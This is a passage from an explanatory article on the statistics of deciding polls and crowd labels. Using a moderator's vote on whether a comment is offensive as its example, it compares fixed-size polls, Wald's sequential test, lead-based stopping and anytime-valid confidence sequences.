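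The extra factor arises because a rule that works for any margin must spread its error tolerance over polls of very different lengths. It grows slowly, from 1.1 at a margin of 0.05 to 2.0 at a margin of 0.0005, so halving the margin still roughly quadruples the votes. The factor does not apply at every margin. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015) points out that Farrell's theorem guarantees it only for infinitely many small margins. Agrawal and colleagues show that the exceptions become rare as the margin shrinks.

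### The indifference zone

The standard solution is to stop requiring the right verdict when the margin is tiny. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced the indifference zone, which Hong and colleagues define by the smallest difference worth detecting. In a poll, the zone is a band around the threshold within which the moderator accepts either verdict. The guarantee then applies only outside the band, where the margin can't be arbitrarily small, so a finite number of votes is enough.

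If the moderator accepts either verdict when the true share is between 45 and 55%, the 269-vote poll suffices. Narrowing this band to 48–52% raises the number of votes needed to about 1,690. The band doesn't have to be centred on the threshold. The forum's rule for closing discussions already had a band from 80 to 85%, because it controlled the error at 80% and at 85% but not in between.

Using a band makes the verdict less informative and less repeatable. After a 269-vote poll with a band from 45 to 55%, "upheld" is good evidence that support is above 45%, but only weak evidence that it is above half. If support is really 51%, a poll of this size rejects the claim 37% of the time, and two such polls give opposite verdicts 47% of the time. A user whose comment the moderator removed could reasonably ask for a second poll and have a good chance of winning it.

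A fixed-size poll with an indifference zone also wastes votes on easy claims. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) explains that any such procedure must meet its guarantee in the worst case outside the zone, which makes it conservative in typical cases. The moderator would collect 269 votes on a comment that 90% of users find offensive, even though three would be enough.

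With more than two possible answers, the usual guarantee may not prevent a poor choice when the top two are close. It applies only when the best answer leads all the others by at least the smallest difference the moderator cares about. Suppose that difference is 5 points, and 40% of users would call a comment offensive, 38% rude and 22% harmless. Either of the first two labels would be acceptable and the third would not, but the guarantee doesn't cover this comment because the top two are only 2 points apart. Hong and colleagues cite counterexamples in which procedures with the usual guarantee fail to choose a nearly best option reliably, so a moderator who wants to avoid the third label has to require that separately.

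Someone also has to choose the width of the band, and statistics can't determine it. Medical researchers face the same choice when they specify the smallest treatment effect that would matter to patients. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) cites a study of blood pressure drugs that set this minimum at 15 percentage points and a study of an ointment against infection that set it at 5. Since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, the 5-point minimum requires roughly nine times as many patients, other things being equal.

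### Whether mistakes near the threshold matter

An indifference zone treats mistakes inside the band as harmless and all mistakes outside it as equally bad. It may be more natural to let the seriousness of a mistake increase gradually with the margin. If 51% of users find a comment offensive and the moderator leaves it up, the decision goes against 51 users in every hundred, but removing the comment would have gone against 49. If 90% find it offensive, leaving it up is a much worse mistake.

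Manski and Tetenov evaluate medical decisions by multiplying the probability of choosing the worse treatment by how much worse it is. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) gives examples in which the more probable mistake has the lower expected loss. A 57% chance of choosing a treatment with 25% mortality over one with 15% gives an expected loss of 0.057 deaths per patient, while an 87% chance of error when mortality differs by 5 percentage points gives 0.043.

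To apply this to a poll, let the loss from a wrong verdict equal the margin m. (The moderator could use 2m, the difference between the two groups of users, which would double every figure below.) In a poll of n votes, the expected loss for a close claim is approximately

m × Φ(−2m√n)

where Φ(−x) is the area of a bell curve more than x standard deviations below its centre. When the margin is zero, the expected loss is zero as well, because neither verdict is worse than the other. When the margin is large, the expected loss is close to zero because the poll almost never gets the verdict wrong. The maximum lies in between, at a margin of about 0.38/√n, where the poll is wrong 23% of the time and the expected loss is

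0.085/√n

With 269 votes, the worst case is a claim with about 52.3% support, and the expected loss is 0.005.

The moderator needs about 73 votes to keep the expected loss below 0.01 for every possible p, and about 290 to keep it below 0.005. The moderator doesn't have to know the margin or exempt any claims. Manski and Tetenov obtain a similar guarantee for trials that compare two treatments, with a worst-case loss that also falls in proportion to 1/√n. They note that cases where the treatments are equally good don't affect this guarantee.

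The calculation is less persuasive when a narrow majority has a right to win. A candidate with 50.1% support would not accept that declaring their opponent the winner was a mistake of size 0.001. The margin also doesn't measure how much people care, and a narrow majority may have far more at stake than the minority.

When a claim has a true answer, a wrong label is no less serious because raters were closely divided. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) uses the example of judging from a photograph whether someone is an adult. Raters agree about most people over 25 or under 15, but they divide almost evenly over someone within a year or two of 18. A shop that sells alcohol to a 17-year-old has broken the law however old the customer looked. The paper therefore counts every wrong label as one error, whatever the margin. The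 expected loss is then highest for a claim at the threshold, where it is half the loss from one error however many votes are collected.

### What this implies for spending

The benefit of extra votes depends on how much they reduce the chance of error, and for very close claims they hardly reduce it. So the fact that a very close claim has a true answer is not enough reason to collect many more votes on it. The table compares the benefit of going from 101 votes to 201, assuming the majority is right about the fact.

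| Share who would give the majority answer | Error with 101 votes | Error with 201 votes | Reduction in expected loss if every error costs 1 | Reduction if an error costs the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 42% | 39% | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| 52% | 34% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.0012 |
| 55% | 16% | 8% | 0.079 | 0.0040 |
| 60% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.019 | 0.0019 |

The hundred extra votes help most at 55%, whether all errors count equally or each is weighted by the margin. They help more at 51% than at 60% if errors count equally, but about six times as much at 60% as at 51% if errors are weighted by the margin. Even when errors count equally, Chen and colleagues recommend setting aside the few most ambiguous items when the budget is limited and spending the money on easier ones.

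Holding every claim to a strict error tolerance requires a very different number of votes. If margins are spread evenly, as they nearly were on Microsoft's platform, claims with margins between 0.005 and 0.01 are a tenth as common as claims with margins between 0.05 and 0.1. Each needs about a hundred times as many votes, so together they need ten times as many. The next band, with margins ten times smaller, needs ten times more again, and the average number of votes per claim has no upper limit. Anyone who judges many claims therefore has to give up the tolerance for the closest ones, either by accepting either verdict or by giving none.

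A narrow majority is also only weak evidence about a factual claim. The table is based on the assumption that the majority is right, but a poll can measure a 55% majority precisely even when the majority is wrong. The shop would therefore do better to ask for identification than to collect more judgments.

Many buyers of votes specify an error tolerance anyway, because they find it easier than putting a price on mistakes. Abraham and colleagues considered charging a monetary penalty for each wrong answer, but found in their work with a commercial platform that customers had great difficulty naming an amount.

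## Stopping when one side leads by a set number of votes

A poll of fixed size often continues long after its result is clear. If the first 40 users all call the comment offensive, the moderator learns very little by asking the other 229. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a method for stopping sooner. The moderator weighs the evidence after every vote and stops once it is strong enough. For a simple majority, this means stopping when one answer is a set number of votes ahead.

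### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test decides between two exact hypotheses about p. Suppose again that support is either 55% or 45%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the votes so far if support is 55%, divided by their probability if it is 45%. The moderator proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each yes vote, multiply the ratio by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. After each no vote, multiply it by 0.45/0.55, or 0.82.
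3. Uphold the claim if the ratio has reached an upper boundary B, reject it if the ratio has fallen to a lower boundary A, and otherwise ask another user.

The error tolerances determine the boundaries. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, gives a short proof. Any sequence of votes that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable at 55% support as at 45%. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the chance of rightly upholding the claim is at least B times the chance of wrongly upholding it. If the moderator wants these chances to be 95% and 5%, B should be 0.95/0.05, or 19. By the same argument, A should be 1/19.

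The test always ends eventually, and the chance that it lasts beyond n votes falls at least exponentially as n grows.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test of the same two hypotheses needs fewer votes on average under either hypothesis, unless it has a higher error rate under at least one of them. For example, a test can't reduce the average number of votes at 55% support by using more at 45% without raising an error rate.

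The theorem requires that the votes be independent and all have the same chance of being yes, and that this chance be one of the two values in the hypotheses. If support is actually 50%, a different test might finish sooner on average. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* cites a 1962 paper by L. Weiss on tests that minimise the largest average number of observations. The theorem covers only the average number of votes, so a single poll can be very long.

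### From a ratio to a lead

When the hypotheses mirror each other, such as 55% and 45%, a yes vote and a no vote cancel exactly, so the ratio is 1.22 raised to the power of the lead. A count of 15 to 0 therefore gives the same ratio as 60 to 45. The ratio is 16.6 at a lead of 14 and first passes 19 at a lead of 15, where it reaches 20.3. The moderator can keep asking users until one side is 15 votes ahead, without calculating the ratio.

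The lead rule stops collecting judgments when one side leads by d votes. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) call it δ-margin majority voting in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, and the 2026 version of their paper explains its equivalence to Wald's test.

The two sides can have different required leads. If the moderator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly keeping a comment but only a 1% chance of wrongly removing one, the boundaries become 0.95/0.01, or 95, and 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. The moderator then removes the comment if yes leads by 23 votes and keeps it if no leads by 15. Reaching a decision takes about 211 votes on average at 55% support and 146 at 45%.

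A simple lead doesn't work for thresholds other than one half, but Wald's test does. In the forum's rule for closing discussions, the hypotheses are 80% and 85% support. A yes vote is only slightly more likely at 85% support than at 80%, while a no vote is a third more likely at 80% than at 85%, so one no vote cancels nearly five yes votes. With 5% error tolerances, the test takes roughly 290 votes on average if support is 80% and 320 if it is 85%, compared with about 640 for the fixed-size poll.

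### Accuracy and average length

The lead rule is the same as the gambler's ruin, an old problem in probability. Two players start with d coins each, and the loser of each round pays the winner one coin until one player has none left. In a poll, each vote is a round, and the lead is the net number of coins the leading player has won.

Let q be the chance that a single vote is right. For the moderator's question, q is the share of users on the majority side. Let r = q/(1 − q) be the odds that a vote is right. If q is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1.

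Take any sequence of votes in which the right side wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence has the same length, but the wrong side wins it. Because the original had d more right votes than wrong ones, it was rᵈ times as probable. The right side is therefore rᵈ times as likely to win as the wrong side, and the two chances add up to 1, so

probability of a right verdict = rᵈ/(1 + rᵈ)

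For the average number of votes, the MIT notes use a result called Wald's identity. Each vote moves the lead towards the right side by 2q − 1 on average. The average final lead must equal this amount multiplied by the average number of votes. Since the final lead is d after a right verdict and −d after a wrong one, its average is d × (rᵈ − 1)/(rᵈ + 1). Dividing gives

average number of votes = [d/(2q − 1)] × (rᵈ − 1)/(rᵈ + 1)

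If 80% of votes are right and the required lead is 3, rᵈ is 4³ = 64. The verdict is right with probability 64/65, or 98.5%, and the poll takes an average of 5 × 63/65 votes, or about 4.8. A fixed-size poll needs 11 votes to be that accurate.

For the moderator's comment, with 55% support and a required lead of 15, rᵈ is 20.3. The verdict is right 95.3% of the time. Voting takes an average of 150 × 19.3/21.3, or about 136 votes, roughly half the 269 that the fixed-size poll needs.

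The next table gives the smallest lead that keeps the error within 5% for each level of support.

| Share on the majority side | Required lead | Error | Average votes | Fixed-size poll for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 7 |
| 70% | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 17 |
| 60% | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | 67 |
| 55% | 15 | 4.7% | 136 | 269 |
| 51% | 74 | 4.9% | 3,336 | 6,763 |

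The saving is larger when the moderator tolerates less error. For an error of 0.1% at 55% support, the required lead is 35 and the average poll takes about 350 votes, compared with 951 for a poll of fixed size.

Halving a small margin still roughly quadruples the number of votes, because it doubles the required lead and halves the average progress per vote.

### When the margin is not what the moderator assumed

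The required lead of 15 is based on support of 55% or 45%, and the moderator doesn't know the true figure. Here is how the same rule performs at other levels of support:

| Share who would endorse the claim | Chance of a right verdict | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.99% | 19 |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 25 |
| 60% | 99.8% | 75 |
| 55% | 95% | 136 |
| 52% | 77% | 201 |
| 51% | 65% | 219 |
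| 50% | no majority to find | 225 |

This rule settles easy claims quickly, which removes one drawback of the fixed-size poll with an indifference zone. Judging a comment that 90% of users find offensive takes 19 votes on average instead of 269. Verdicts on claims inside the zone, where support is between 45 and 55%, are no more reliable than with the fixed-size poll, and at 51% support more than a third of them are wrong.

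When opinion is evenly split, the rule takes d² votes on average. If the lead is currently L, the next vote changes it to L + 1 or L − 1 with equal probability. The average of (L + 1)² and (L − 1)² is L² + 1, so the squared lead grows by 1 per vote on average. It starts at 0 and has to reach d². With d = 15, that takes an average of 225 votes, and each side is equally likely to win.

A rule that keeps its error within 5% at every margin must usually run forever when support is split exactly evenly. The lead rule always stops, so it lacks that guarantee. This is why it can average 136 votes at 55% support, well below the 420-vote lower bound for rules that have the guarantee.

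### How long a single poll can take

The number of votes needed varies widely around the average. At 80% accuracy and a required lead of 3, 52% of polls end after three votes. In the rest, one side is ahead by one vote, and each further pair of votes has a 52% chance of ending the poll. About 25% of polls therefore end after five votes, 12% after seven, and 11% take longer.

The moderator's polls vary much more in length. With 55% support and a required lead of 15, about a tenth finish within 45 votes and half within 109. A tenth take more than 260, and one in a hundred takes more than 480. About 9% take more than the 269 votes of the fixed-size poll.

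A moderator with a limited budget might stop at 269 votes and give no verdict if neither side has led by 15 by then. At 55% support, this would leave about one poll in eleven undecided but halve the average cost.

Raters can vote in batches even when the stopping rule is checked after every vote. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out that no poll can end before one side has d votes, so the first d raters can vote simultaneously. Later, if yes leads by 6 and the required lead is 15, the moderator can safely ask nine more people at once, because the poll can't end in fewer than nine votes.

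### Tests on real and simulated votes

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis compared the formulas with votes from the Bluebirds dataset, in which 39 paid online workers each labelled the same 108 images, whose correct labels were known. For each image and required lead, they simulated 1,000 polls by drawing votes at random from the 39. For one image that 69% of workers labelled correctly, the formulas predicted that a required lead of 3 would give the right answer 92% of the time, after 6.5 votes on average. The simulated polls were right 93% of the time, after an average of 6.7 votes.

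The predicted accuracy fell within the simulation's 95% confidence interval for 94% of images with a required lead of 2 and 95% with a lead of 3, as one would expect if the formula were exactly right. The simulation returned each vote to the pool before drawing the next, which made the votes independent, as the formula assumes. According to the paper, the agreement therefore mainly confirms the algebra.

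For required leads of up to 3, drawing each worker at most once, a slightly harder test, changed the accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points and the average number of votes by less than 0.1. With a required lead of 5, the differences grew to about 2.9 points and 1.2 votes, and about 2% of polls ran out of workers. Predictions were also close for a bank's reviews of possible money laundering, but those simulations drew votes with replacement too.

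Requiring a bigger lead makes the verdict less accurate on images that most workers label incorrectly. For one image that only 36% of workers labelled correctly, raising the required lead from 2 to 6 votes reduced the simulated verdict's accuracy from 24% to 3% and increased the average poll from 3.6 votes to nearly 20.

Such images also limited the overall accuracy. Across the dataset, a single vote was right 63.7% of the time, a lead of 2 was right 70.8% of the time, and a lead of 4 was right only 75.5% of the time, after 10 votes on average. A majority of five was as accurate as a lead of 2, but the lead of 2 took 12% fewer votes, averaging 3.4 instead of 3.9. The difference is small partly because the majority-of-five poll also stopped early, as soon as one side had three votes. The lead of 2 took 32% fewer votes than a full five.

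The paper's stress tests used artificial votes with an average accuracy of 75% and a required lead of 3, for which the formula predicts that 96.4% of verdicts are correct. Even when individual raters' accuracies ranged from 51% to 99%, the share of correct verdicts stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the prediction, about as close as chance variation allows. If the moderator draws a new rater at random for each vote, only the average accuracy matters. The formula would not apply if the choice of the next rater depended on the count so far.

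Dependence between votes did much more damage. In this test, each vote copied the previous one with a fixed probability and was otherwise independent:

| Chance of copying the previous vote | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 91.5% |
| 30% | 88.4% |

Copying produces runs of identical votes, and a run of three is enough to end the poll. When the chance of copying was 30%, the error rate was about three times as high as predicted, and the polls ended sooner than predicted.

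The researchers also varied the share of items for which "yes" was the correct answer from 10 to 90%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the reliability of a yes verdict does depend on that share. Suppose 10% of comments have 55% support for removal and the rest have 45%. With a required lead of 15, about 95% of all verdicts are right, but only 69% of the removed comments deserve removal, because comments that should stay outnumber those that should be removed by nine to one.

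### Is 7 to 2 as good as 6 to 1?

Under the lead rule, polls that end 7 to 2 and 6 to 1 are equally trustworthy because both have a lead of 5. Early users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, objected that these results are not the same. According to Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, the platform eventually dropped the rule from its standard options.

Condorcet concluded that only the lead matters. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows how surprising this is by comparing a 12 to 0 jury vote for conviction with a 507 to 493 vote. If every juror has the same known accuracy, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its lead is 14 instead of 12. List adds that the prior probability of guilt also matters, but for any given prior, the lead contains all the relevant evidence from the votes. So a jury that wants to be especially sure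 before convicting should require a fixed lead, such as 8 votes, instead of a fixed proportion, such as ten twelfths.

The reasoning is correct under its assumptions. A 7–2 vote has one more yes and one more no than a 6–1 vote. If each rater is known to be right 70% of the time, the extra yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 7/3, and the extra no divides them by 7/3. The majority is therefore right with probability 98.6% in both cases.

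People who run polls rarely know how accurate raters are on a particular claim, but the votes provide some evidence of it. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compare a 10 to 0 vote with a 56 to 44 vote. The first would be surprising if jurors were right less than 79% of the time, and the second would be surprising if they were right more than 61% of the time. It is more reasonable to conclude that the first jury found its case easier than to assume that both juries were equally accurate.

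Their model starts with every accuracy between 50 and 100% equally likely, then updates these probabilities using the votes. The 10 to 0 verdict then has a 99.95% chance of being right, while the 56 to 44 verdict has only about an 88% chance, despite its larger lead. For List's juries, the chance is 99.99% at 12 to 0 and about 67% at 507 to 493. If the lead stays the same while the jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict rises towards one half.

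The objection is therefore right whenever accuracy is unknown. It also applies to the moderator, who wants to know what most users think and doesn't know p. If every p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the same calculation gives a 96.5% probability that most users agree with a 6 to 1 result and a 94.5% probability that they agree with a 7 to 2 result.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis agree that the exact count matters, and reply that one can use it to estimate accuracy during the poll. They also start from a range of possible accuracies and update it after each vote to estimate how reliable the verdict is and how many more votes the poll will take. The table compares three ways of judging results with a lead of 5.

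| Final count | Accuracy known to be 70% | Accuracy unknown, between 50 and 100% | Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 98.6% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| 7 to 2 | 98.6% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 to 3 | 98.6% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| 11 to 6 | 98.6% | 88.1% | 90.3% |

Their estimates are a little higher than those in the middle column because they assume the majority is right when updating the raters' accuracy, which makes the raters seem more accurate than the votes alone justify.

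Both methods also assume that raters do better than chance. If a pool could just as easily be wrong 70% of the time as right 70% of the time, the odds between the two answers stay at one to one whatever the vote. One of the paper's examples uses a weaker assumption, that any accuracy from 0 to 100% is possible but higher values are more likely, with an average of two thirds. A 3 to 1 majority is then right with probability 67%, compared with 81% if accuracies below one half are impossible.

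The assumption that raters do better than chance was too optimistic for the Bluebirds images. With a required lead of 2, and rater accuracy assumed equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100%, the method predicts before any votes arrive that 84.7% of verdicts will be right, but only 70.8% were. The paper also reports a closer match for polls that ended with particular counts, such as 2 to 0, where the predicted accuracy was 84.8% and the actual accuracy was 84.3%. That comparison leaves out about a quarter of the simulated polls, which must have been right only about 35% of the time for the overall figure to be 70.8%.

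Equal leads can also differ in strength when raters are not equally accurate on true and false claims, and the larger poll can then be the stronger evidence. Suppose raters recognise 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Two raters will disagree 48% of the time if the claim is true and 32% of the time if it is false, so a disagreement is evidence for the claim. A 7 to 2 result in favour is therefore one and a half times as strong as a 6 to 1 result. If the two accuracies are swapped, it is only two thirds as strong. List proves the general result, and Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis name unequal error rates as a limitation of their own model because such rates are common in fraud detection and medicine.

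If accuracy is unknown but the same for true and false claims, the required lead should grow as the poll gets longer. Under Romeijn and Atkinson's assumptions, a lead of about 18 after 100 votes is as convincing as a 6 to 1 vote. Stopping rules that don't assume a particular accuracy raise the required lead similarly.

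## Stopping rules when the margin is unknown

The lead rule controls the error only if the moderator guesses the margin well. A moderator who doesn't want to guess needs an anytime-valid rule, which keeps the error within the tolerance whatever the margin is and however often the moderator checks the count.

### Checking an ordinary test after every vote

A tempting method is to run a standard significance test after each vote and stop at the first result significant at the 5% level. The test calculates how often an evenly divided population would produce a count at least as lopsided as the one observed. Such a population would split 6 to 0, in either direction, 3% of the time, so that count is significant.

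That would be fine if the moderator had planned to ask exactly six users. But a moderator who would otherwise have kept asking, even up to a hundredth user, has many opportunities to get a lopsided count by chance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the consequences in 1969, and Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) reproduced their table by simulating 10,000 polls of an evenly divided population for each maximum length.

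| Maximum number of votes | Polls that declare a majority |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 150 | 26% |

All of these verdicts are false, because the population has no majority. If support were slightly above one half, nearly half of the verdicts would still be wrong. About 11% of polls would then reach a wrong verdict within 100 votes, compared with at most 2.5% for a single test.

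Medical statisticians faced the same problem when they checked the results of drug trials before the last patient had enrolled. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference between two identical treatments as 14% after five checks, 19% after ten, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand. These figures are higher than those for votes partly because a trial's first check covers many patients, while fewer than six votes can never pass the test.

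The error climbs more and more slowly, since each check uses almost the same data as the one before, but it never levels off. In an evenly divided population, the lead typically grows like √n, and the test requires a lead of about 1.96√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the lead will repeatedly come close to √(2n × ln(ln n)), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. A stricter test therefore only postpones the false verdict, and *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) concludes that no fixed significance boundary limits the error if checking never ends. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* describes a common habit in psychology of collecting more data whenever a result narrowly misses significance, and notes that anyone who persists is certain to reach significance even when there is no effect.

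If the number of checks is known in advance, using a stricter test at each one can control the overall error rate. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson restored an overall error of 5% over ten checks by testing at the 1.07% level each time. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the checks beforehand, which a moderator can't do when a claim may need 20 votes or 20,000.

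### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true p in 95% of polls of one particular size. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each vote, and in at least 95% of polls all of these intervals contain p. The moderator can uphold the claim once the whole interval lies above the threshold and reject it once the whole interval lies below. The verdict can be wrong only if that interval misses p, which happens in at most 5% of polls.

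The idea goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that the definition is equivalent to a guarantee at any stopping time, including one that someone picks afterwards because the count looked most convincing then. The moderator can also resume a poll that has ended, for example after a complaint, without invalidating the guarantee.

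In exchange, the intervals are wider. After 269 votes split about evenly, an ordinary 95% interval extends about 6 percentage points on either side of the observed share, compared with about 12 for Howard and colleagues' simplest formula and about 10 for the rule described below. Their best general method stays within twice the ordinary width as the number of observations grows 100,000-fold. A method with intervals twice as wide needs roughly four times as many votes for the same precision.

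No confidence sequence is tightest at every number of votes. The total chance of ever missing p is limited to 5%, so a method that uses less of this allowance early in the poll has more left for later. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that the intervals that shrink fastest in the long run are therefore looser at practical sample sizes. A moderator who expects to need between 50 and 500 votes should choose a method that is tight in that range.

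### Betting against a tie

Proofs of such guarantees usually rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, which is easiest to understand as a fact about gambling.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each vote at even odds, never staking more than they have. If the population is evenly divided, these bets are fair, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. The average outcome is still $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, the average would be above $1 even if the gambler lost everything the rest of the time.

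The gambler's money therefore measures the evidence against a tie. A moderator who stops when the money reaches $20 will stop on an evenly divided claim at most 5% of the time, even if the moderator checks after every vote for years.

All this holds for any betting strategy, but a good one makes money quickly when opinion is not evenly divided. A gambler who knew that support was 55% would stake a tenth of their money on yes each time. Without that knowledge, the gambler can learn from the votes. After y yes votes out of n, they bet as if the chance that the next vote is yes were (y + 1)/(n + 2). They stake nothing on the first vote, because this estimate is one half. If the first vote is yes, the estimate rises to two thirds, and they stake a third of their money on another yes. If k is the number of votes for the trailing side, the gambler's money after n votes is

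2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, k))

dollars, whatever order the votes came in.

### The prior-posterior-ratio rule

With a 5% tolerance, the gambler has to reach $20, which is 1/a. Turning the fraction upside down gives the stopping rule that Jain and colleagues recommend. Stop, and declare the leading side the winner, when

(n + 1) × C(n, k) / 2ⁿ ≤ a

A unanimous poll continues after seven votes, when the left-hand side is 8/128, or 0.063, and stops after eight, when it is 9/256, or 0.035. With one dissenting vote, the poll can stop at 11 to 1, where the left-hand side is 13 × 12/4,096, or 0.038. With two, it can stop at 14 to 2.

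| Votes for the trailing side | Ordinary 5% test passes at | Prior-posterior-ratio rule stops at | Lead required by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–0 | 8–0 | 8 |
| 1 | 8–1 | 11–1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10–2 | 14–2 | 12 |
| 5 | 15–5 | 20–5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23–10 | 29–10 | 19 |
| 20 | 36–20 | 46–20 | 26 |
| 100 | 131–100 | 153–100 | 53 |

Unlike in the lead rule, the required lead grows as more judges dissent. A long, close count suggests a narrow margin, and a small lead is weak evidence when the margin is narrow.

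The name comes from a second derivation of the formula, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first vote and updates by Bayes' rule after each vote. The stopping rule uses the ratio of the prior density to the posterior density at one half. The prior density there is 1, and the posterior density is the left-hand side of the stopping rule. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. Whatever the true p is, the ratio at that p behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets, so Ville's inequality applies.

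For a 6 to 1 vote, the Bayesian calculation gave a 96.5% probability that most users agree. The stopping rule requires much more evidence because that probability is an average over all kinds of claims, many of them easy, and the rule has to limit the moderator's risk of error even on the hardest claim.

The rule's error rate is lower than the nominal 5%. When support is exactly one half, the rule stops at most 5% of the time and picks each side equally often, so it picks any given side at most 2.5% of the time. Raising support above one half cannot make a verdict against the claim more likely, and the same holds in reverse below one half, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2.5% at every margin. A moderator willing to accept a 5% chance of error can set a to 0.10 and stop at 7 to 0.

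The rule also works for other thresholds if the posterior density at the threshold replaces the density at one half. For the forum that closes a discussion only when more than 80% of users agree, three no votes in a row are enough to reject the claim, since 4 × 0.2³ is 0.032. Upholding it takes 29 yes votes in a row. The two numbers differ because a population with 80% support often produces a long run of yes votes but rarely three no votes in a row.

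### What ignorance of the margin costs

The next table compares the average number of judgments the rule needs with the lower bound for rules that must work at every margin, and with the size of a fixed-size poll planned by someone who knows the margin. The rule's averages are approximate.

| Share who would endorse the claim | Fixed-size poll, margin known | Lower bound, margin unknown | Prior-posterior-ratio rule, a = 5% |
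|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 80% | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| 70% | 17 | 26 | 55 |
| 60% | 67 | 105 | 250 |
| 55% | 269 | 420 | 1,150 |
| 51% | 6,763 | 10,600 | 37,000 |

For the moderator's comment, not knowing the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Setting a to 0.10 lowers the average at 55% support to about 1,000 votes. The rule needs few votes on easy claims, and at 90% support it finishes sooner than the lead rule with a required lead of 15, which takes 19 votes.

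Jain and colleagues prove that the average number of votes their rule needs approaches the lower bound as the error tolerance approaches zero. At ordinary tolerances it is two or three times the bound, but earlier rules did worse. Most of them divide the tolerance among all possible stopping times, for example by allowing an error proportional to 1/n² at vote n, so that the total stays below 5%. This counts the risk of error separately at each check, although consecutive checks nearly always agree. With the 1/n² division, a unanimous poll would need 21 votes using Hoeffding's bound, or 14 using exact binomial probabilities.

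In simulations with 66% support and a 1% tolerance, the prior-posterior-ratio rule needed about 124 votes, compared with a lower bound of about 72. A method that Haddenhorst and colleagues published in 2021 needed 871, and a version given the margin needed 469. The method's theoretical guarantee on the number of votes grows more slowly as the margin shrinks, but the constants in its formula are so large that this didn't help.

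A further experiment tested the effect of assuming the wrong margin. In a simulated network of 1,600 computers, some of them malicious, a client asks batches of 20 for the result of a calculation and takes the most common answer. Wald's test was set up on the assumption that at most 10% of the computers were malicious. When the true share was higher, it exceeded its 0.5% error tolerance, while the prior-posterior-ratio rule stayed within it. In a related simulation with ten possible answers, Wald's test always finished first, as expected, because it has to account for fewer possibilities.

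### Several possible answers

If raters can choose among K answers, Jain and colleagues apply the two-answer rule to the two leading answers, ignore votes for the others, and replace a with a/(K − 1). The smaller tolerance allows for the K − 1 other answers that might wrongly overtake the best one. For the moderator's three labels the tolerance becomes 2.5%, so a unanimous poll stops after nine votes instead of eight. With the actual split of 40%, 35% and 25%, the poll stops after roughly 4,200 votes on average, against a lower bound of about 1,270.

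Another rule builds a separate interval for each answer's share and stops when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others. This took longer in all of their experiments, even though it seems to use more information, since every vote changes every interval. The table shows average votes at a 1% tolerance, using the faster pairwise version of each rule.

| Shares of the answers | Prior-posterior-ratio rule | Garivier's 2013 rule | Rule of Shah and colleagues |
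|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 218 | 346 | 1,158 |
| 40%, and three of 20% | 298 | 468 | 1,516 |
| 35%, 33%, 12%, and two of 10% | 33,660 | 47,205 | 117,988 |

The method doesn't require a list of answers in advance. The moderator can divide the tolerance into an endless series of shrinking portions and assign the next ones whenever somebody gives a new answer, though this takes slightly more votes.

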